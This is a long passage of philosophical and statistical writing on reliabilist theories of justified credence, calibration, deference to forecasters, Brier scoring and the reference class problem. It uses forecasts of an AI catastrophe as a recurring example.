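Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), objects that the theories of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all let a person break the probability axioms and still have fully justified credences. With the die, for example, Anna could have a credence of 1/3 in an even number because the result is less than 4, and a credence of 2/5 in an odd number because it is greater than 1. Each credence matches the probability of its proposition given its ground, so each is doxastically justified by Pettigrew's definition. But the two credences add up to 11/15, and the axioms require them to add up to 1.

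Beddor begins with a person's prior, which is her credence before she gets any evidence. Bayesians who require only that priors obey the probability axioms can't fault someone like Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and whose other credences are consistent with this. According to Beddor, Ira's prior is defective because it is inaccurate in the real world and in worlds like it.

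To measure this, Beddor takes the average accuracy of a credence over all the worlds relevantly similar to the person's own. The illustration uses two worlds, one rainy and one sunny, and measures accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Beddor calculates the averages for credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in rain, and a credence of 0.5 can be added for comparison:

| Credence in rain | Accuracy if rainy | Accuracy if sunny | Average |
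|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The credence of 0.2 does better than 0.9 because it is closer to one half, the share of worlds where it rains. The best credence is that share, just as the best forecast for a group of events is the group's truth-ratio. Beddor proves more generally that under any strictly proper rule, the most reliable prior spreads credence evenly over the relevantly similar worlds and gives none to any others. This is because average accuracy over a finite set of worlds gives each world equal weight, so it equals the expected accuracy calculated by someone who considers them all equally likely. Under a strictly proper rule, that person expects her own credences to be the most accurate, so the even distribution must have the highest average. The even distribution obeys the probability axioms, so an incoherent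 set of credences can never have the highest overall score.

Beddor's even distribution differs from the older rule that a person without evidence should spread her credence over every possibility. The older rule would give substantial credence to worlds where a demon deceives everyone, which Beddor thinks leads to scepticism. Beddor's theory excludes those worlds if they are not relevantly similar to ours.

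This makes justification depend partly on luck. Suppose two people have the same experiences and the same priors, but one of them lives in a world where a demon makes appearances misleading. If the relevant worlds are those near each person's own, only the person in the ordinary world has justified priors. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Beddor notes that a reliabilist could instead count worlds where conditions are normal for forming beliefs, but does not choose between the two options. The most reliable prior for an AI catastrophe would equal the share of similar worlds in which one occurs, so Ruth and Martin could disagree about which worlds are similar and be unable to settle it by observation.

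Once a person has evidence, Beddor scores the process they use to update their credences. Suppose it rains in half of the similar worlds, and the view from the window correctly indicates whether it is raining in 90 percent of cases, in both wet and dry weather. Someone who ignores the window and keeps a credence of 0.5 has an average accuracy of 0.75. Someone who moves to 0.9 when it looks wet and 0.1 when it looks dry has an average accuracy of 0.91. A process that always gave full credence to the truth would score 1, but nobody has the evidence to use it. Beddor therefore requires an available process to give the same credences whenever the evidence is the same. If the person starts with the most reliable prior, always learns something true, and knows that they have learned it, the most reliable available process is to update by Bayes' rule.

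### Does the best attainable score answer Dunn?

A theory based on average accuracy has to set a threshold for being reliable enough. Beddor conjectures that the threshold is the highest score the person can attain on the topic. His formula requires a score above the threshold, but nobody can score above her own maximum, so here the requirement has to mean "at least" the threshold. For credences based on evidence, the standard is the most reliable updating process available to her.

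This gives the right verdicts about the birds. The cardinal process has an average Brier score of 0.21, the best possible with a red patch, so its credences are justified. The timid process has a better score, 0.17, but this is much worse than the 0.0475 that is possible with a blue patch, so its credences are not justified. Dunn's example therefore refutes theories that use the same threshold for every topic, but not every theory that measures reliability by average accuracy.

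Unlike calibration, the new threshold also gives grounds to fault the doctor who judges whether a finger is broken by swelling alone when she could have asked about pain.

| Process | Average Brier score | Best score from the available evidence | Shortfall | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid blue jay | 0.17 | 0.0475 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Doctor who ignores pain | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

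The shortfall combines the loss from poor calibration with the loss from ignoring useful evidence. Tang needs a separate condition about more inclusive grounds to handle the doctor example, but comparing scores with the best available score makes that condition unnecessary. Clifton makes the same point about the urn example in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*. Someone who looks only at the number on the ball has an expected squared error of 0.25, while someone who also looks at the colour has almost none.

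But Beddor's threshold depends on what is attainable given a person's cognitive limits as well as her evidence. If a birdwatcher cannot help giving 0.6 to a blue jay whenever she sees a blue patch, then 0.6 is the best she can do, so it is justified on Beddor's theory, though still unreliable on Dunn's. Tang had raised this problem before Beddor's paper, with the example of someone who knows that q is false and that p implies q, but cannot combine the two to infer "not p". She gives "not p" a low credence by some other process. Even if no better process is open to her, her credence hardly seems perfectly justified.

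Clifton replies that it does not matter whether a credence is "perfectly justified" if the person has no alternative, and that having only poor processes may prompt her to look for better ones. Beddor likewise accepts that a person with limited powers of reasoning can have justified priors that fall short of the ideal. This is reasonable for deciding whether to criticize her, but less helpful for deciding whether to rely on her number. If a birdwatcher can only say 0.6 and blue jays are more common than that, her number is still too low.

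For that purpose, it is better to let the evidence alone determine what is attainable. Tang considered this but doubted that a defender of the Brier score could say which credences a person's evidence permits without a separate theory of evidence. Beddor's rule for updating largely removes this difficulty. It allows any process that gives the same credences on the same evidence, and the best of these is the one with the best average score. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the best credence is the frequency of truth given the evidence, as in Pettigrew's theory. Calibration and average accuracy still rank credences differently when the evidence differs, but given the same evidence, the credence with the best average score is the calibrated one.

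Clifton objects that Tang's and Pettigrew's theories cannot guide anyone who does not know the objective probabilities, and proposes "statistical reliabilism" instead. On this view, a credence is justified only relative to a set of available processes, a set of statistical models and a chosen measure of reliability. One measure is the average Brier score on past cases, which a person can calculate without knowing any objective probabilities.

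In Clifton's example, two friends walk through a field and each write down how confident they are that a flower is a corncockle, then check a guidebook. When they come to a new flower in dim light, one of them can choose between their credences by comparing their average scores on all the earlier flowers, or only on those they saw in dim light. The dim-light cases resemble the new one more closely. But if half of the earlier flowers were in bright light, she has only half as many cases, and chance is more likely to distort the comparison. Clifton concludes that the more inclusive ground, which here includes the dim light, is not always the better one to use. If she had seen no flowers in dim light before, she would have to assume that the bright-light scores were still a good guide.

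## Deferring to a calibrated forecaster

In Clifton's example, a person standing in dim light can compare two records and choose the better credence. A listener often has less to go on, perhaps only one number and good reason to think that the person who stated it is calibrated. Suppose a man hears Ruth give a 30 percent chance that a court will strike down a law. He knows nothing about the case, but he believes that 30 percent of the things to which she gives this number happen. He has no reason to think this one more or less likely to happen than the others, so his credence should also be 0.3. With A for the event and Cr for the listener's credence, the rule is:

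Cr(A | Ruth says x, and she is calibrated on questions like A) = x

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Ruth is calibrated on questions like this one, and not just on those already settled. A listener who is unsure of this has to average over the possibilities. Suppose he is 80 percent sure that her forecasts of 10 percent come true 10 percent of the time, and thinks that otherwise they come true 25 percent of the time. When she says 10 percent, his credence should be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13.
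- He has no other evidence about the event. If he has just read that the court struck down the law, he should ignore her forecast.
- She is giving her real opinion, as she did in her record, and has no special motive to exaggerate.
- The way her number reached him does not favour her mistakes. A newspaper that quotes Ruth only when her number is far above everyone else's may print mostly overestimates, even if her forecasts as a whole are calibrated.

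### Expert functions

*A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published 1986) gives a more general version of this idea. A set of probabilities is an expert function for someone if, for every proposition, she would adopt the expert's probability as her own credence on learning it. *Deference Done Right* (Pettigrew and Titelbaum 2014) lists several candidates for experts, including very rational people, objective chances and a person's own future credences. A forecaster who is calibrated on court rulings is an expert in a much narrower sense, because the listener defers to her only about rulings, and only when he has no evidence of his own.

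In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to someone. A database expert has more information than the listener, while an analyst expert is better at judging what a given piece of information supports. The difference matters when the listener knows something the expert doesn't. Suppose one of the judges withdraws after Ruth has given the ruling a 30 percent probability. A listener who defers to her only for her information now knows something she had not considered, and he can't work out from her 30 percent how to adjust for it. If he defers to her judgment of evidence, he can ask what probability she would give the ruling supposing that this judge withdrew, and adopt her answer.

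A forecaster with friends at the court and one who reads public documents carefully could have the same calibration score, so the score does not show which kind of expert a forecaster is. The difference could matter for forecasts about AI, because the first forecaster's friends would be no help to Ruth there, while the second's skill in weighing evidence might be.

### Trusting an expert without copying her

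Gaifman's condition is a problem if the expert doubts her own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest. Suppose a listener learns exactly what a modest expert's probabilities are. He is now certain what they are, but she might be only 70 percent sure, so he cannot adopt all her probabilities.

One repair, which Hall and others proposed in the 1990s, is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if she learned that hers were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Their counterexample has two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 0.2, so she would lose every even-money bet. But if she learned what her own probabilities were, she could work out which possibility was true. A listener who thinks the two equally likely therefore satisfies the repaired principle,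 even though he would be foolish to let her bet for him.

They propose instead that a listener defers to an expert when he prefers to use her probabilities rather than his own for any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which requires that if he learns that her estimate of some quantity is at least t, his own estimate must be at least t too, and likewise for "at most". For any one quantity, he meets this condition exactly when he expects her estimate to be at least as accurate as his own under every reasonable scoring rule, not just the Brier score.

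A forum post based on their work, *Local Trust*, gives an example with a weather forecaster, Alice, who always says 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent. Before hearing her forecast, a listener gives rain a probability of 40 percent. If he learned only that she had said at least 75 percent, he would move to 75. But if he learned that she had said exactly 75, he would move to 70, because he thinks she is slightly overconfident at 75. These numbers are consistent if he thinks it always rains when she says 100, and that she says 75 five times as often as 100.

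Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Alice would buy it whenever she says 75 or 100 percent. If she buys for the listener, then for every six tickets he expects to lose 2 cents on each of the five she buys at 75 and gain 28 cents on the one she buys at 100, for a total gain of 18 cents. On his own, he would never buy a ticket. If he could hear her forecast before deciding, he would buy only when she says 100 and gain the full 28 cents. He can therefore trust her more than himself and still improve on her forecast.

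### Combining two calibrated forecasts

Two forecasters can both be calibrated and still disagree about every case. In Dunn's example, one doctor always says 0.7, while another asks about pain and says either 0.5 or 0.9. A patient who hears 0.7 from the first and 0.9 from the second should adopt 0.9, because the second doctor is better informed.

Averaging their forecasts would give 0.8 for the painful fingers, 90 percent of which are broken, and 0.6 for the others, 50 percent of which are. So the average of two calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated.

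Averaging goes wrong in a different way when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose 1 percent of events of some kind happen, and Ruth and Martin, who are both calibrated on these events, each give the next one a 10 percent chance. The average is 10 percent, but their forecasts together support a probability of 55 percent.

Since Ruth is calibrated, hearing her forecast alone should move a listener from the base rate of 1 percent to 10 percent, or from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 9. As with the gap between her and Martin on AI, that takes evidence 11 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Her forecast must therefore be that strong, and so must Martin's. If their evidence is independent, the listener can multiply by 11 twice:

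1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99 = 11/9

Odds of 11 to 9 are a probability of 11/20, or 55 percent. "Independent" here means that Ruth's forecasts give no information about Martin's, either among the events that happen or among those that don't. The following counts give an example with 40,000 events, in which each forecaster assigns a probability of 10 percent to 55 percent of the events that happen and to 5 percent of those that don't.

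| Events | Happened | Did not happen | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 39,600 | 1% |
| Ruth says 10% | 220 | 1,980 | 10% |
| Martin says 10% | 220 | 1,980 | 10% |
| Both say 10% | 121 | 99 | 55% |

Each forecast is ten times the base rate, so each is evidence that the event will happen, and two separate pieces of evidence are stronger than one. If Martin had only read the same report as Ruth and drawn the same conclusion, his forecast would add nothing and the answer would be 10 percent. Partly shared evidence could give a figure in between. For example, if, given Ruth's forecast, Martin's were only three times as likely when the event is going to happen as when it is not, the combined probability would be 25 percent.

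For an AI catastrophe, Ruth says 10 percent and Martin says 1 percent. If they were both calibrated on such questions and had independent evidence, the combined odds would be the product of their odds divided by the base-rate odds. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Combined probability | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
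| 5% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% |

If the base rate is 0.1 percent, even Martin's forecast is a reason to worry more. If it is 10 percent, Ruth's forecast adds nothing and Martin's is a reason to worry less. Nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes, or how far Ruth's and Martin's evidence overlaps, so a listener could not confidently combine their forecasts even if he knew that both forecasters were calibrated.

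Averaging has one advantage even without these assumptions. A 5.5 percent forecast will have a Brier score about 0.002 better than the average of Ruth's and Martin's scores, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Averaging is therefore safer than picking one of their forecasts at random. It also makes sense if they have the same evidence and make unrelated errors in judging it, since the errors will partly cancel.

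### When the forecaster is oneself

A person can also treat her own judgment as a source with a known record. Calibrationism is the view that her credence should match how reliable she can expect her judgment to be. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses the view using a case from Adam Elga. A pilot flying to Hawaii calculates that she has enough fuel to get there. Ground control then warns her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. People who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time about what their evidence entails. Many philosophers think her credence that she has enough fuel should fall to 0.5, even if her calculation was correct.

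The pilot might reply that she has done the sum and the answer is "enough fuel", so she must be one of the lucky ones. Calibrationists rule this out by requiring her to assess her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. They compare her to a thermometer that is right half the time and reads 53 degrees. Nobody should argue that it is 53 degrees and the thermometer reads 53, so it must be working today.

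Critics such as Thomas Kelly think she should not lower her confidence all the way to 0.5. The evidence from the fuel gauge favours "enough fuel", and the warning favours neither answer, so her total evidence still favours "enough fuel".

Schoenfield's dilemma concerns which proposition should get the credence. Suppose the pilot is 60 percent reliable, and she concluded there was enough fuel when her evidence supported the opposite. One version of calibrationism assigns 0.6 to there being enough fuel, because she judged that there was, while the other assigns 0.6 to there not being enough, because her evidence supports that.

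Schoenfield argues that the version based on her judgment makes rationality too easy. Suppose a philosophy department announces that all its talks at three on Wednesdays will be about epistemology. Someone with an excellent record of getting talk times right concludes that the next epistemology talk must be at three on a Wednesday. This inference is fallacious, since the announcement allows epistemology talks at other times. But this version still counts her confidence as rational because her record is good.

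One response is to apply the principle only when a person has positive evidence of her reliability. Schoenfield replies that people usually have such evidence, as in this case. A calibrationist could add that a good record doesn't count when the reasoning is bad. But by the same logic, a bad record shouldn't count when the reasoning is good, so a pilot who had calculated correctly could ignore the warning.

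Another response is that matching one's reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a rational credence. The person who made the mistake about the talks would then have no rational credence. The pilot's case would be even stranger. Because her evidence entails the right answer, she would have a rational credence only if she had enough fuel, so it could be rational for her to turn back only if she did not need to.

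The version based on what the evidence supports avoids these problems, and Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa defend it. But the thermometer comparison no longer supports this version. If a thermometer is right half the time, a person should be 50 percent confident in its reading, not in whatever the temperature really is.

A principle of this kind can also make people correct the same mistake twice. Suppose a parent gives a child a 0.8 chance of winning a dance competition, then learns that such credences have always been 0.2 too high. The parent can infer that the evidence supports 0.6. But under the principle, the parent's credence should be 0.2 below whatever the evidence supports, which would be 0.4.

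Defenders can reply that the pilot who misjudged her evidence has only propositional justification for the credence this version recommends, since she would not have reached it by good reasoning. This reply makes the recommendation less odd but does not explain why the reliability of her judgment should determine her confidence in something she did not judge to be true.

Schoenfield suggests keeping the version based on judgment but treating it as a rule for reasoning. The rule would govern what a person does with a conclusion she has reached, without implying that her evidence supports the resulting credence. This fits the way listeners use forecasters. A colleague who hasn't seen the announcement can sensibly rely on the person who is usually right about talk times, even if that person's belief about the next talk is unjustified.

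Applying the rule to Ruth's credence in an AI catastrophe takes some care, because Schoenfield measures reliability by how likely a judgment is to be correct. Ruth and Martin make the same judgment, that a catastrophe is unlikely. Across all 100 of Ruth's settled questions, the outcome she thought more likely occurred 78 times. If she uses that record, her credence should be 0.78 in no catastrophe and 0.22 in a catastrophe. If Martin had the same overall record, he would have to adopt the same credences, however much more confident he had been.

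Ruth does better to use only the judgments she made with similar confidence. She would then correct her forecast from 10 to 15 percent, as a reader of her record might, and both would be assuming that the record applies to AI. Dawid's coherent forecaster cannot make such a correction. But people can use calibrationism as a rule for reasoning when they have found that their probabilities are not as good as they thought.

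## What a single outcome can show about a single probability

Ruth and Martin will probably not live to see their forecasts of an AI catastrophe scored. But a historian in 2101 could look up the probabilities they gave, compare them with what happened, and calculate their Brier scores.

| Result | Ruth's Brier score | Martin's Brier score | Probability Ruth gave it | Probability Martin gave it | Evidence |
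|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 for Ruth |
| No catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 to 1 for Martin |

Ruth has the better Brier score after a catastrophe, and Martin does after a safe century. The last column gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the historian assumes that one of their two numbers was right and initially considers both equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a catastrophe should make her 91 percent confident that Ruth's was right, while a safe century should make her only 52 percent confident that Martin's was. A safe century, the weaker evidence, is also much more likely, since even Ruth gives it a probability of 90 percent.

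Weak evidence adds up when forecasts are repeated. Christiano's 10 percent was for a single year. If he repeated it every year while someone else said 1 percent, and the event never occurred, the ratios would multiply and favour the other forecaster by about 10 to 1 after 24 years. But Ruth and Martin each made one forecast for the whole century, so the historian has only one result.

A single outcome can't show that 10 percent was the right probability for a catastrophe this century. The best score goes to whoever gave the highest probability to what actually happened. A man who was certain of a catastrophe because of a dream would get a perfect score of 0 if it happened, though a reliabilist would still call his credence unjustified.

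### If nobody is left to keep score

Many published forecasts are about human extinction, and these can be scored only if humanity survives. Any comparison of such forecasts would therefore favor the lower one, however great the risk had been. Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity don't have this problem, because plenty of people would be left to score them.

This also stops the Brier score from rewarding honesty. If judges can penalize a forecaster only when humanity survives, then someone with credence p in extinction who reports x expects a penalty of (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x is 0. If her credence is 10 percent, she expects a penalty of 0.009 for reporting 10 percent and none for reporting 0.

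### Could any outcome refute 30 percent?

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* is an essay against "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. It argues that calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole policy, not of any single estimate. Suppose a superforecaster, someone selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance. Her number is useful because she gives 17 percent to hundreds of other things, and about 17 percent of them happen. The essay argues that no outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30 percent was wrong, because a good outcome fits the 70 percent and a bad one fits the 30. It concludes that such a number gives us no information about the world.

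The essay is right about calibration, since a single forecast is a group of one, whose truth-ratio can only be 0 or 1. But Goldman attributed reliability to types of process, not to single beliefs, and a single credence could likewise be justified by the process that produced it. Whether Ruth's probability for AI is justified would then depend on whether it comes from the same reliable policy as her probabilities for elections. The essay doubts that it could, because superforecasters achieve their calibration on questions with short horizons, many precedents and regular feedback.

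The essay is also right that no outcome strictly refutes 30 percent, but this is true of every probability except 0 and 1. Even a hundred dry days in a row are possible when the chance of rain each day is 30 percent. An outcome can still count against a forecast, but it can favor a rival forecast by a factor of at most 1 divided by the probability the original forecast gave it, because the rival can give it a probability of at most 1.

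| Forecast of catastrophe | Strongest evidence against it from a catastrophe | Strongest evidence against it from no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30% | 3.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

A single outcome therefore can't provide much evidence against a forecast of 30 percent, but it can against a forecast near 0 or 1. If no catastrophe occurred, that would favour a forecast of 50 percent over one of 95 percent by 10 to 1, although the essay says that no outcome could settle a disagreement between the two. This evidence would be as strong as the evidence a catastrophe would provide for Ruth over Martin. The forecasts would need a deadline, because without one there would never be a point at which the safe outcome had occurred.

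The essay contrasts P(doom) with estimates of how deadly Covid was. If an epidemiologist had put the fatality rate at 10 percent instead of 1 percent, hospital data would soon have shown her mistake. These are also Ruth's and Martin's numbers. Suppose 100 people catch the virus and one dies. Each survivor favours 1 percent by only 1.1 to 1, and the death favours 10 percent by 10 to 1, but together the 100 cases favour 1 percent by more than 1,200 to 1. One patient's survival is no better evidence than one safe century, but the epidemiologist can settle the matter because she has many patients and can treat them as cases of the same kind.

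The essay adds that even if someone's P(doom) matched the actual risk, it would do so by luck. This is a reliabilist complaint, like the one against Halim, who is confident of sunshine because he likes the sun. But the complaint assumes that there is an actual risk to match. If there is, a P(doom) can be wrong about the world after all, even if nobody can find out.

### A defence of numbers for unique events

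Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that probabilities for one-time events are clearer than words. If an expert says people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, her readers will want to know how unlikely, and she can answer "5 percent." The post also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. A person can give 50 percent to heads on a fair coin, and also to one of two outcomes of a process she knows nothing about.

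These arguments defend numbers as a way of expressing opinions, and would apply equally to Halim's 90 percent. Alexander's argument from track records is more relevant to reliability. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17 percent chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. That number has several merits:

- About 17 percent of the things to which the team gives this probability happen.
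- Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number.
- It rises and falls with relevant news.
- An oil company that relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one that used random numbers.

If critics refuse to call this number a probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability", provided they use it the same way. He then gives a 20 percent shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

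That number can respond to news, but it lacks the other merits. The Cosmos Institute essay reports estimates from 0 to 99 percent, so forecasters do not converge on it. There is no set of similar forecasts to check for calibration, and no long run of similar decisions. Even the 17 percent depends on the team's other forecasts. The House of Representatives never impeached Biden, so a forecast of 5 percent would have scored better on that question.

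Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks everyone knows enough to give one. He argues that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50 percent, and that people who find that absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world.

The 50 percent figure depends on how one divides the possibilities. A person who knew nothing could also distinguish a safe century, a catastrophe with survivors, and extinction. Giving each 50 percent would break the probability axioms, and giving each a third would lower the probability of extinction to 33 percent. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, describes the same problem with two coin tosses, which have three possible results if one counts only the number of heads, but four if the order matters.

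Most technologies are harmless, but that is useful evidence about AI only if AI is like them. Alexander thinks AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so he does not estimate its risk simply by counting technologies.

### What kind of event would it be?

Every event belongs to many classes, and the same type of event can be more frequent in one class than in another. The problem of choosing between them is called the reference class problem. Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail this one. Both methods are reasonable and usually give different answers. A better estimate would account for both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but it is far from obvious how to combine them.

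An AI catastrophe raises the same problem more severely. The Cosmos Institute essay suggests that it could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list other reference classes that people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They think we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

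A rough calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Dawid's rain forecaster estimated the chance of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If someone counts 1,000 earlier technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.1 percent that AI will. If she classes AI as a more intelligent newcomer, she might count only the arrival of modern humans, which went badly for other human species. With one bad case out of one, the formula gives 67 percent. Neither number deserves much trust, and Ruth's and Martin's both lie between them.

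Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt that track records can test forecasts of rare events, stress that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. A probability can therefore be useful even when there are rival reference classes, but for AI the plausible classes lead to very different estimates.

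Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative interpretation of probability has some version of the reference class problem, though philosophers once saw it as a problem mainly for people who define probabilities as frequencies. If probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence one includes, and if it is a physical tendency, it depends on which features define the set-up. People who treat probabilities as credences can avoid the problem by accepting any coherent credence, but then they cannot explain why anyone should be guided by one. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities credences leaves open which facts should constrain them.

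Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. Catastrophe would then have one probability given that AI is a new technology and another given that it is a more intelligent newcomer, and the two would not conflict. He concedes that this does not settle which one a person should use. Under Tang's theory of justified credence, the answer would depend on the ground on which Ruth's credence actually rests. But if that ground is a set of arguments about advanced AI, there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

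### Individual probabilities in statistics

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate one person's risk. Dawid's example is the probability that a man named Sam will die within a year. They can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, then narrow the class to people who also share traits such as his smoking habits and diet. Each choice of class gives a different rate, and a class defined by every fact about Sam contains only him.

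Dawid also considers the reverse approach, which starts with a forecast for each individual and checks the forecasts against frequencies in every group that a scorer could pick out using only the forecaster's information. He proved in the 1980s that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these checks, the difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero in the long run.

This comes close to giving each individual a correct probability, but only in an infinite sequence. Any finite number of the forecasts could be changed and the sequence would still pass every check, so the result does not fix the probability of any particular event. Some people would instead define that probability by imagining many repetitions of history, which Dawid considers closer to science fiction than to science. He says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things". He would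 still give a probability that a particular prisoner will commit a violent act if released, and would let others judge it by his general forecasting record. If his forecasts have passed enough relevant tests, others can have "some limited confidence" in that probability.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, set forecasters a goal that does not require finding anyone's true probability. In their example, a program estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years, and a medical board examines patients' files. Each file contains either the patient's real outcome or one drawn at random using the program's probability. The program succeeds if, for every test A in a chosen set, the board cannot use A to tell the two kinds of file apart by more than a small margin ε:

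|P(A accepts a file with a real outcome) − P(A accepts a file with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

In stricter versions, the board can also see the program's probabilities, ask it about other patients, or read its code. If the board sees only the probabilities for the patients in the files, success is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within each of many groups of patients.

A single outcome reveals very little about which probability produced it. Suppose someone simulates a century using either Ruth's probability or Martin's, chosen by a coin toss, and tells a board only whether there was a catastrophe. If the board has to say whose probability was used, its best strategy is to answer "Ruth" after a catastrophe and "Martin" otherwise. That strategy would be right 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

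Comparing two forecasters over many cases reveals more than a single outcome can. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that if two models often disagree substantially, data can prove at least one of them wrong. Suppose Ruth and Martin answer 1,000 questions, and on 400 of them Ruth says 10 percent and Martin says 1 percent. The share of these 400 events that happen must differ from at least one of the two forecasts by at least 4.5 percentage points. If 30 happen, or 7.5 percent, Martin's forecasts for these events are 6.5 points too low on average. Adding 6.5 points to each of these 400 forecasts improves his average Brier score over all 1,000 questions by 0.4 × 0.065², or about 0.0017.

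If each model gives the higher forecast in some of the disagreements, the method separates the disagreements into two groups according to which model's forecast is higher. One of these groups must contain at least half of the disagreements. Each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and no Brier score can fall below 0, so the process must end. When it does, the two models' forecasts are close in nearly all cases.

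These methods need a lot of data. The table shows how the number of outcomes they need grows, omitting constant factors and some logarithmic terms. Here α is the share of cases in a class, or the share on which two models may still disagree, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The examples use α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Task | Outcomes needed | Example |
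|---|---|---|
| Estimate the frequency in one class | log(1/δ) / (αε²) | 12,000 |
| Reconcile two models | log(1/δ) / (α³ε²) | 1.2 million |
| Make a program pass k tests of indistinguishability | log(k/(δε)) / ε⁴ | 2.1 million, for 1,000 tests |

The last figure assumes that the program's designers use fresh data for each round of corrections. One round needs about log(k/δ)/ε² outcomes, or 4,000 in this example.

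Even with this much data, Roth and colleagues' method guarantees agreement but not truth. They imagine one world where the probability of rain is one half every day, and another where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the true probability of rain on any day is either 0 or 1, but no one could use a record of the weather to tell which world they were in.

Roth and colleagues do not promise agreement about every individual either. They discuss Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

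Ruth and Martin are in this position with AI, and their records contain few large, testable disagreements. For people like Kasey, Roth and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, or acting on whichever forecast is more favourable to him. An institution can afford this because there are few such people. Acting on the more worrying forecast about AI could be far more expensive, even though it is only one case.

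## Hypothetical calibration over possible cases

Ruth's and Martin's forecasts can be checked against only one outcome this century, but a reliabilist can try to enlarge the sample with possible cases that never occur. On this proposal, Ruth's 10 percent is reliable if a catastrophe would happen in about a tenth of some set of possible cases. It is difficult to say which cases belong in the set.

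### What van Fraassen and Shimony proved

Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*, wanted to show that frequentists can explain why credences should obey the probability axioms. He distinguishes whether an attitude was reasonable from whether events vindicated it. A good performance may vindicate a decision to see a play, but whether the decision was reasonable depends on what the person knew beforehand, such as the reviews. The two are connected because an attitude that nothing could vindicate is unreasonable. For credences, van Fraassen takes vindication to be calibration.

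A single credence can't be calibrated by itself unless it is 0 or 1, so he allows imagined additions but restricts them. Suppose someone gives rain today a probability of 1/6, and then gives 1/6 to an ace on each of 1,000 rolls of a fair die. Her record will probably be well calibrated, but we learn nothing from this about her forecast of rain. She could even have given 1/6 to rain and 1/6 to no rain, and the 1,002 forecasts together would still look well calibrated.

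Van Fraassen therefore adds only cases in which the person gives each proposition the same probability as the corresponding proposition in the original case. He calls a set of credences potentially calibrated if, for any margin of error, some finite number of these additions and some way for the facts to turn out would bring the credences within that margin of perfect calibration. He proves that credences are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the probability axioms.

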